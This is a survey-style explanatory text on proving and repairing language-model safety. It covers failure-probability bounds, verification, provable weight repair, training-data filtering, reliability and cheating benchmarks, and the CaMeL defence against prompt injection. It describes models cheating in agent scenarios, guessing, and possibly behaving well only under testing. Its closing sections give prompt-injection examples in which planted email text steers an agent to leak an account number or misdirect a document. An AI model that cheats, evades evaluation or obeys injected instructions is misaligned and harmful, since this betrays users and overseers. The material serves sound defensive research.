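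A more basic limitation is that the proven bound is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. It can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe, because a lower bound of 10<sup>−14</sup> also holds for a model that gives a harmful answer half the time. The only upper limit in the paper comes from sampling.

The result also depends on the safety check. In the experiments on explosives and Wi-Fi, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The Wi-Fi list included Scapy, a common tool for working with networks, so an answer that named Scapy while warning that hacking is illegal counted as harmful.

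### Bounds from both sides

A search can also prove an upper bound if it adds up the probabilities of the harmless answers too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this. Suppose it has found harmless answers with a total probability of 0.70 and harmful ones with a total of 0.20. The other 0.10 is unexplored and could be either, so the chance of harm is between 20% and 30%, with no sampling error.

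BEAVER always explores the most probable unfinished text next. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no program that explores the tree one text at a time can settle every text above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. They also wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and gave it the same budget. Of 50 prompts designed to make Gemma-3-12B produce toxic language, BEAVER proved that 47 were risky, and the other method proved that 20 were.

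The main experiments tested whether five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic language. Each task used 300 prompts, all containing instructions meant to get around the model's safety training. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a bad answer was above 10%, and as safe otherwise. On toxic language, BEAVER proved that 54 prompts were risky and 142 were safe for Qwen3-4B, but could not classify the other 104. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it proved that 279 were risky and one was safe.

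Proofs of this kind take about as many model runs for a large model as for a small one, though each run of a large model takes more compute. BEAVER needed about 560 runs per toxicity prompt for Qwen3-4B and 511 for Llama-3.3-70B. The number of runs depends on how many different texts the model is likely to write, not on how many weights it has. Each toxicity or code prompt took about two minutes on average. By checking 32 prompts at once, BEAVER finished each set of 300 in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model.

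However, the answers were at most 32 tokens long, or 16 for email addresses, and a 10% chance of harm is far too high for most uses. Stricter limits quickly require many more runs. For Qwen3-4B, each tenfold reduction in the probability of the unsettled texts took five to seven times as many runs. After settling every toxicity text with a probability above 1 in 10,000, at about 4,000 runs per prompt, BEAVER still had 18% of the total probability unsettled on average. This method seems unable to prove a limit of one in a million for open-ended answers, even short ones. Models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer are even harder to bound. For those, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled some chains at random and bounded only the answer that followed each one.

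An operator can make the proof easier by making the model less random. If Qwen3-4B always takes its most probable next word, each prompt has only one possible answer. In this setting, BEAVER reached a verdict on all 300 coding prompts, rating 215 safe and 85 risky. But anyone who has the weights can turn the randomness back on, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Small rounding differences in the calculated probabilities also changed the verdict on three to six of the 300 prompts between two otherwise identical runs.

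### When the questions change

A bound for one prompt covers only that exact wording. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewrite most likely to get one.

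These figures are estimates, not proven bounds. To measure rare failures, the researchers altered the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the difference. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling. When they then sampled from the original models, the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

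A 3/*n* bound can cover many prompts if testers draw them at random from some source, such as a record of what users ask. It then limits the average failure rate over that source. If one prompt in a million always causes a failure and the others never do, the average rate is one in a million. If that prompt becomes a thousand times more common after a news story, the rate rises to one in a thousand, although the model has not changed.

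The bound would still be of some use if developers could limit how much inputs change between testing and use. If no prompt is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most *k* times the original bound. But developers can't rely on such a limit against an attacker, who could find a prompt that makes the model fail and send only that prompt, raising the failure rate to 100%.

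Testers can include attacks in the collection of prompts they sample from, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. They combined requests with thousands of generated sets of instructions and drew 300 prompts at random for each task. From BEAVER's verdicts on the email prompts, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the whole collection was risky for every model. This bound covers the attacks in the collection but not those invented later.

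### The worst case of the whole network

A guarantee that holds against any opponent would have to cover every input. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reviews the guarantees available for large language models and finds none of this kind. Some apply to software placed around the model, such as Erase-and-Check, a filter proven to withstand attacks of limited size. Others are statistical and apply to a distribution of prompts. Monitors such as AgentSpec check an AI agent's actions during a run against written rules. Collections of tests can find failures but cannot prove there are none. The tree searches apply to the model's own weights, but only for the prompts they examine.

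Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi improve one step in verifying a transformer. The part of a transformer called attention gives each word a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The network then uses these weights to average values linked to the words. A verifier may have only a range for each score, and it must find the lowest average those ranges allow. Their method, Vertex-Softmax, finds this minimum exactly, whereas earlier methods approximated it.

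Suppose three words have the values 0, 5 and 10, and each word's weight before scaling can be anything from 1 to 3. Raising a word's weight pulls the average towards its value. The lowest average must therefore give full weight to the smallest values and minimum weight to the rest, so the only question is where to switch from one to the other:

| Weights | Average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15/3 = 5 |
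| 3, 1, 1 | 15/5 = 3 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 25/7 ≈ 3.6 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 45/9 = 5 |

The minimum is 3. With *K* words there are only *K* + 1 cases to compare, instead of the 2<sup>*K*</sup> combinations of highest and lowest weights.

The improvement is large for small networks. One small network only had to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. The share of its correct answers that provably stayed correct when each pixel's value changed by up to 0.03 rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. The largest networks in the experiments had one transformer block, while large language models have dozens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a better bound from the separate score ranges alone. Further progress will need information about how the scores depend on each other, or better bounds elsewhere in the network.

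### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Proofs can be shorter if researchers understand how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. With only about 17 million possible inputs, they could run each network on all of them and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) operations.

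The researchers then studied the parameters of one network and confirmed that the others work the same way. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one, and the network copies the numbers with the most weight. A proof can check the weighting and the copying separately, without trying every combination of four numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
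|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Split the network into parts and check each fully | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation within the parts as well | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

There is a trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its conclusion. Splitting the network into parts makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers it by 25 more points. Only the proven accuracy changes, not the networks' actual accuracy. The researchers found signs that a more faithful explanation improves the trade-off.

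*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. Gross and colleagues proved that their programs give a valid bound for any weights, so a mistaken explanation weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Suppose ten unexplained effects each change a score by up to 1 in either direction. In practice they would mostly cancel, but the proof has to allow for a total change of 10. These allowances build up from one part of the network to the next, until the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out.

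Researchers also had to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of simpler features. In tests on a language model with 33 million weights that writes short stories, the bounds were meaningful for single layers but too loose to guarantee anything for the full model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap. When only the strongest feature at each unit remained, these crosscoders kept 63% of their performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty.

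*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees over a continuous range of inputs. The method therefore works only on networks that current verifiers can handle.

### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Another approach is to replace the network with a weighted automaton, a simpler mathematical object that has a finite number of states and reads a text one token at a time. Each token can move the automaton between states, and each move has a weight. The automaton multiplies the weights along every possible route and adds the products to get the text's probability. Computer scientists already have methods for comparing automata and proving their properties.

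Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, describe how to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton. They first rewrite attention as a set of running totals, updated with each token. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the transformer's output for the combined text. If every row is a combination of the same *r* basic rows, an automaton with *r* states can reproduce the outputs exactly for texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise it approximates them, with an error that depends on how far the table is from having this form.

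The difficulty is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10 billion beginnings of up to two tokens and as many endings, so the table has about 10<sup>20</sup> entries. Allowing beginnings and endings to be one token longer multiplies the number of entries by about 10 billion. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer, and they expect any similar approach to face the same trade-off between accuracy and computation.

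They also propose a statistical test for whether a model's outputs closely match those of a known automaton. The number of samples this test needs also grows exponentially with text length, and a close match can still hide rare failures. If the model's and automaton's output probabilities can differ by a total of 0.01, the chance of a harmful answer can differ by 0.005. In a billion uses, the model could then give 5 million more harmful answers than the automaton predicts. By comparison, a million sampled answers with none harmful would limit the total number of harmful answers in a billion uses to about 3,000.

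## Repairing existing models by changing their weights

Bounding a model's failure rate does not lower it, so if the rate is too high, developers have to change the model's weights. They can train the model further on feedback, edit particular facts, remove a body of knowledge, or train a new copy without the unwanted material. None of these methods comes with a proof about what the model will do. Provable repair provides one, but only for inputs chosen in advance.

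### Further training on feedback

The usual repair is more reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for better answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that it keeps its other abilities. Training then looks for new probabilities *q* that maximise

average reward − *β* × (distance between *q* and the original probabilities *p*),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the best solution has a simple form. The probability of each answer *y* with reward *r(y)* becomes proportional to

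*p(y)* × e<sup>*r(y)*/*β*</sup>.

Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, harmful answers score 0, all others score 1, and *β* is 0.1. Perfect training divides the odds of harm by e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000, which leaves a chance of roughly 5 in a million. With finite rewards the chance never reaches zero, and the reduction applies only to prompts for which the scores were right.

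*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the highest reward that any method can reach for a given amount of change to the model. Best-of-N, a simple method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, already comes close to this limit. Better training algorithms could therefore add little reward for the same amount of change, and a consortium might do more good by improving how answers are scored.

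Further training can also damage a model when a developer has only a few examples of a failure. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, gave five small language models a few dozen prompts that had led to toxic text about groups of people. Retraining all the weights reduced a measure of bias by 84% to 97%, but it made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, which measures this error, rose to between 5 and almost 300 times its original value. Commercial developers use far more data and avoid this damage, but they still have no guarantee of how a model will respond to any individual prompt.

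### Editing facts and removing knowledge

Editing is more precise. Some layers of a transformer work roughly like a lookup table, in which a list of numbers *k* (the key) stands for a phrase such as "the Eiffel Tower is in" and the layer's weights *W* turn it into another list *Wk* (the value) that leads to "Paris". The simplest way to store a new value *v* for the same key is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*<sup>T</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*k*).

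Multiplying the edited matrix *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, but the output for any other key *j* also shifts, by (*v* − *Wk*) times (*k*·*j*)/(*k*·*k*), unless *j* is at right angles to *k*. The editing method AlphaEdit reduces such side effects by removing the part of the change that would affect a large sample of neutral text. The method protects other knowledge only to the extent that the sample represents it.

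The equation guarantees only what one layer produces for one key, so the model may not give the new answer when a user words the question differently. Editing also requires an old fact and a new one to replace it, and Hsu and colleagues point out that a tendency to write toxic text has no such replacement.

Developers can use circuit breaking to remove a whole body of knowledge. They train the model to keep its internal activity the same on harmless text, and to shift it on unwanted text until it is at right angles to the original activity. This is meant to scramble whatever the network calculates about the unwanted subject. More training can often restore removed knowledge.

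### Leaving material out before training

A model that was never trained on dangerous material has no knowledge of it to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. To filter the data, they first searched each document for words on a list. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the main training data.

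Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models scored at chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as models whose safeguards were added after training.

The evidence comes from tests that are hard to design. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Filtering also didn't stop models from using information they received later, such as a passage in the prompt containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

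Filtering training data requires training a new model at full cost, so it doesn't strictly repair an existing one. It also works better for excluding knowledge than for preventing habits. A developer can leave out papers on a dangerous subject, but has no particular documents to remove to prevent guessing or cheating.

### The smallest change that corrects chosen inputs

Provable repair starts with a list of inputs and a specification of the correct output for each. It then looks for the smallest change to the weights that makes the network satisfy the specification. This is very hard for an ordinary network because changing a weight can switch units on or off, which changes the formula for the output.

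*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids the problem by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The other uses that on/off pattern and the new weights to calculate the output. For a fixed input, the output then changes linearly with the weights of any one layer.

In their example, a network with one input and three hidden units outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 for the first, and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the changes to three weights, the new outputs are

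−0.5 − 0.5*a* and −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c*.

The first requirement means *a* must be at least 0.6. With *a* = 0.6, the second requires 1.5*b* + *c* to be at least 1.7. The smallest total change is *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0, and the outputs become −0.8 and −0.2. Larger problems have the same form, known as linear programming, and standard software solves them quickly. The software either finds the smallest change or proves that no change to that layer will work.

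Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights that classified only 18.6% of 752 misleading photographs correctly. After a repair that took eight and a half minutes, it classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Retraining it the ordinary way also got all 752 right, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13 to 15 points.

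They also repaired an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network that violated a safety property. The repaired network provably satisfies the property at every point on ten flat slices through its five-dimensional range of inputs. Outside those slices, the researchers tested 5,466 inputs that had violated the property, and the repair fixed all but 290. It broke none of another 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly before.

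### Later repairs and the largest networks

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that leaves the network's structure unchanged, so it needs no second copy of the network. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) extends guarantees to whole regions of inputs. Its program calculates bounds on the output as a function of the new weights, then chooses weights that keep those bounds within the specification. The program solved all 423 single-property problems that the paper took from the 2022 verification competition, each within 45 seconds. It also edited BERT, a transformer that classifies text, by changing only the last few layers.

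Another approach is to use a verifier to find an input that breaks the specification, repair the network's behavior on that input, and repeat until the verifier shows that no such inputs remain. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this loop can go on forever when the range of inputs has no limit. If the loop stops, the guarantee covers the whole specification. But the method needs a verifier that can handle the network, which rules out large language models for now.

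Correcting a list of errors can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *WARP* (spring 2026), Hsu, Chen and colleagues repaired BERT and a smaller related model on lists of 47 to 108 sentences that attackers had altered to cause mistakes. The repaired models got every listed sentence right. On other altered sentences, accuracy rose from 22% to 69% in the best case and from 37% to 44% in the worst. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by 6 to 15 points, even though the researchers had required several hundred correct answers to stay the same. Without that requirement, it fell almost to zero.

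*FORGE*, by the same group, brings provable repair to models that write text. The program works through an answer as follows:

1. Find the point where a toxicity classifier first rates the text as toxic, and the token most responsible.
2. Try other likely tokens in its place and sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
3. Find the smallest change to the last layer, within a restricted set of changes, that gives the best acceptable token a higher score than the toxic ones.
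4. Generate the answer again, and undo the change if the text has become noticeably more toxic.

Step 3 is exact because the score of a token is just *w*·*h*, where *w* is that token's row of weights in the last layer and *h* is the network's internal description of the text so far. The requirement

(*w*<sub>acceptable</sub> − *w*<sub>toxic</sub>)·*h* ≥ 0.1

is a straight-line condition on the weights, like the ones in the three-unit example. The program adds similar conditions to keep the model's choices the same in neutral text and in answers it has already repaired.

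The largest models that Hsu and colleagues repaired have about 3 billion weights, over 4,000 times as many as SqueezeNet. In tests on 1,886 prompts not used in the repair, average toxicity fell by 71% to 90%, and perplexity rose by 6% to 20%. The proof covers only the prompts used in the repair, and it guarantees that certain tokens score higher than certain others after the same preceding text. It assumes that the model always picks its highest-scoring token, and it relies on a classifier to identify toxic text. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, only 9 of the 42 prompts needed a repair.

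Size is probably the smaller obstacle. Step 3 adjusts only the last layer, with four values for each number in *h*, so repairing a model with 3,000 such numbers means choosing 12,000 values. A frontier model would have more, but not vastly more. Everything ran on a single GPU. Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* also enforces exact conditions on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, in this case on how strongly each word of a chosen sentence influences how the model classifies it.

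The main difficulty is covering every possible prompt, because users can write far more than anyone can list. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that a skill has been removed from small networks for whole classes of inputs, including small shifts in the numbers that represent each token. But replacing a single token shifts those numbers about 324 times as far as the proof allows. The method also needs an exact rule for what counts as the skill, and most real harms have no such rule.

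### How dependable models were in late 2026

Developers have used the less formal methods extensively on current models, so these models show what those methods achieve at full scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on four versions of each question. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

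The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images. But the top models got almost every question right at least once in four tries, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it consistently. An average score of 90% could mean that a model always fails the same tenth of the questions, or that it fails every question one time in ten. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates these cases by rewording each question several times and counting a model as reliable on that question only if it gets every version right.

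Two other sets of tests cover guessing and cheating. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. It published the figures for Claude and Gemini in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The security company Gray Swan counts how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios, and published its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

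| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Cheating, as a share of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Rates this far apart suggest that developers' choices matter a lot. If one company can get cheating below 1%, a rate of 50% is avoidable. But the models differ in size, design and settings as well as in training, so the table can't show how much any one method contributed. It also shows that reducing one failure doesn't guarantee reducing another, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but guessed most. A model that lowers its guessing rate by declining questions it could have answered also becomes less useful, and one that declined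 every question would score 0%.

A rate of 0.8% means about 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs like those in the test. Even a much lower rate would not be a guarantee, because the rate would be an average over Gray Swan's scenarios and, like any bound estimated from samples, could rise when the tasks change.

### Can training remove a behaviour completely?

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) argue that making a behaviour rare is never enough to prevent it. They prove, within their mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

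The idea is to describe the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each sentence of the prompt that fits the bad part better than the good one shifts the odds towards the bad part, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million and every sentence is ten times as likely under it as under the good part, six sentences make the odds even and eight raise the bad part's share to 99%.

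The conclusion depends on that factor of ten. If training made the two parts respond to prompts almost alike, so that each sentence shifted the odds by only 1%, an attacker would need about 1,400 sentences, which a limit on prompt length could prevent. A real network also may not behave like a mixture of fixed parts. The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists but doesn't establish how hard it is to find. It covers only the model, so outside restrictions can still block the resulting action.

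The first assumption, that the behaviour has some chance of occurring, is harder to avoid. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, and the reward formula given earlier never lowers a probability to zero. An operator can exclude improbable tokens, but a token that is improbable after one prompt may be probable after another. Wolf and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to doubt any claim that training alone has eliminated a behaviour, though it does not quantify the remaining risk.

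### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to two causes. The first is pre-training, which they show would produce errors even if the training text contained none. No pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, for example, so it can only know the ones it has seen often enough. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share the text leaves out. If a fifth appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays after pre-training.

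The second cause is the way people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, which is always better than nothing. If a wrong answer cost three points, guessing would earn

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A model trained with this rule should answer only when it is fairly sure.

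The argument about pre-training assumes that the model gives an answer and that its probabilities match the training text. A model that later learns to say "I don't know" can therefore avoid such errors. Kalai and colleagues also apply their analysis to models that search for information or reason before they answer. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used an odd definition of error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one.

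The guessing rates fit the argument about scoring. They range from 4% to 59% among models released within months of each other, which would be surprising if pre-training fixed the rate. A consortium could act on this cheaply by publishing tests that penalise wrong answers, without access to anyone's weights. Penalising wrong answers still requires knowing which ones are wrong, so the approach works best for questions whose answers someone can check.

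### Using a model's internals to guide repair

Repair would be easier if engineers could see which weights cause a failure, as a programmer can find the faulty line of code. In *FORGE*, Hsu and colleagues did this to a limited extent by switching off parts of the network one layer at a time and measuring how much the toxicity fell. In one Llama model, the most responsible layer was about two thirds of the way through, and repairing the middle layers worked best. In a Qwen model, it was close to the output, and repairing the last layer worked best.

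In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model read the weights of tiny networks, some with only 433 weights, and edited them directly. It removed all 16 flaws it detected. In 14 cases, the repair spoiled no correct decisions among about 420,000 tests, and in the other two it spoiled 2 and 18. *Tree-Ising* (2026) notes that such edits depend on judgement, with no guarantee that a better edit doesn't exist. It replaces that judgement with a mathematical search for a small set of weights to change, and applies this to small reasoning models.

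Large models may be easier to understand than researchers used to think. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons (individual units) in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. This disputes the standard view that a single neuron mixes many unrelated concepts. It could help engineers decide where to look, but it would not by itself support a proof, which has to allow for the worst that the other 10% could do and for whatever the neurons do together.

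In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A consortium could therefore use interpretability to find faults and choose repairs in the next few years, but complete explanations of frontier models are much further off.

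### How well developers can rule out hidden faults

Faults are hardest to repair when developers haven't noticed them. Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could go unnoticed because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

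METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, the reassurance will weaken as models improve.

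### What a consortium would need

The most basic requirement is access to the weights, which companies hold for the strongest models. Nobody can edit a model, repair it provably or check the resulting certificate without its weights. Filtering also requires the training data and the money for a complete training run. But a consortium can test a model for guessing or cheating through the interface that customers use.

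The consortium could start with models whose weights are public. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that these were six to twelve months behind closed models. However, nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone can change a repaired copy again. For closed models, governments could make access a condition of funding or contracts. Company staff could run the repairs on company computers while independent inspectors checked the certificates, so the weights would never have to leave the building. METR's review is a precedent for showing outsiders nonpublic material.

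A consortium would also need a shared collection of failures with agreed correct answers, a much larger set of ordinary tasks to detect damage from each repair, and some tests that developers never see. People would have to agree on what belongs in each, and they may disagree about subjects such as toxicity. The technical work could begin at once with certificates for lists of known failures in open models. It would have to continue indefinitely, because a certificate applies to one exact set of weights and someone has to check it again after every further round of training.

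## Running an unverified model inside software with proven limits: CaMeL

A developer can also limit what a model's output can do without changing the model's weights. These limits don't require access to the weights, and they still hold after further training. They matter most for AI agents, which are models connected to tools that send email, open files or pay bills.

Agents are exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Dongol (2026) gives an example in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has looked up her account number and can open web pages. The email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site, with the account number included in the address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number.

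Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, mark outside text as untrusted, or filter it. These methods help, but Dongol reports that attackers who adapted their approach got past twelve recent defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system meant to limit the damage even when an attacker fools the model that reads the email.

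### Two models and an interpreter

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL's three parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
- A reading model handles untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
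- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks the rules for that tool.

A rule is a small Python function. It receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to Bob at the address in his last email." The planning model might produce this program:

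1. *document* = open the file "budget"
2. *message* = fetch Bob's last email
3. *address* = ask the reading model for the address in *message*
4. send *document* to *address*

An attacker has altered the email so that it gives the attacker's address as Bob's and includes an instruction to forward all the user's messages. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards messages and the planning model never receives the email. However, the reading model returns the attacker's address to the program as Bob's.

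The rule applies at step 4. Suppose it allows the email only if the recipient is one of the document's permitted readers, Alice, Bob and Carol. The attacker is not one of them, so the interpreter blocks the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a computer, uses this kind of rule as its example.

If the attacker had inserted Carol's address instead, this rule would have let the email go to the wrong person. A stricter rule could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, as one rule in *CaMeLoT* does for direct messages. That would stop the switch to Carol, but it would also block Bob's real address, which comes from an email too.

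### Tasks lost and time added

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluation found a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. An independent test in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) found a larger drop. The table gives the *ToolFence* results for the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo and three other test sets.

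| Test set | Where the attack hides | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | With CaMeL | Successful attacks: no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text the agent reads | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Text the agent reads, or its stored memory | 71.5% | 45.3% | 40.2% | 10.4% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 67.2% | 44.4% | 38.1% | 12.3% |
| AgentLAB | Several records, spread over a long task | 62.4% | 40.1% | 76.3% | 35.2% |

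CaMeL stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average run took about 13 times as long (81.7 seconds instead of 6.3). Some attacks in the MCPTox benchmark succeeded because CaMeL's design assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted. The planning model relies on those descriptions, so a false one can change the plan itself.

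Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own design, ToolFence. ToolFence completed 64.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, also stopped every attack, and took only 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent. But it uses a language model to decide whether to permit steps missing from the original plan, so part of its protection depends on that model's judgement.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's two-model structure from that of its rules. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with and without the rules. Adding the rules reduced the number of completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished without the rules, and in none of the 588 that finished with them.

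The structure alone therefore stopped over 99% of these attacks, and the rules caused much of the loss. The rules are still needed, because a real attacker would choose attacks that the structure might not stop. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the structure is enough because the attack needs a step that would never appear in the plan. The other third includes the combinations a real attacker would choose. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that matched each possible instruction to a tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose the tools.

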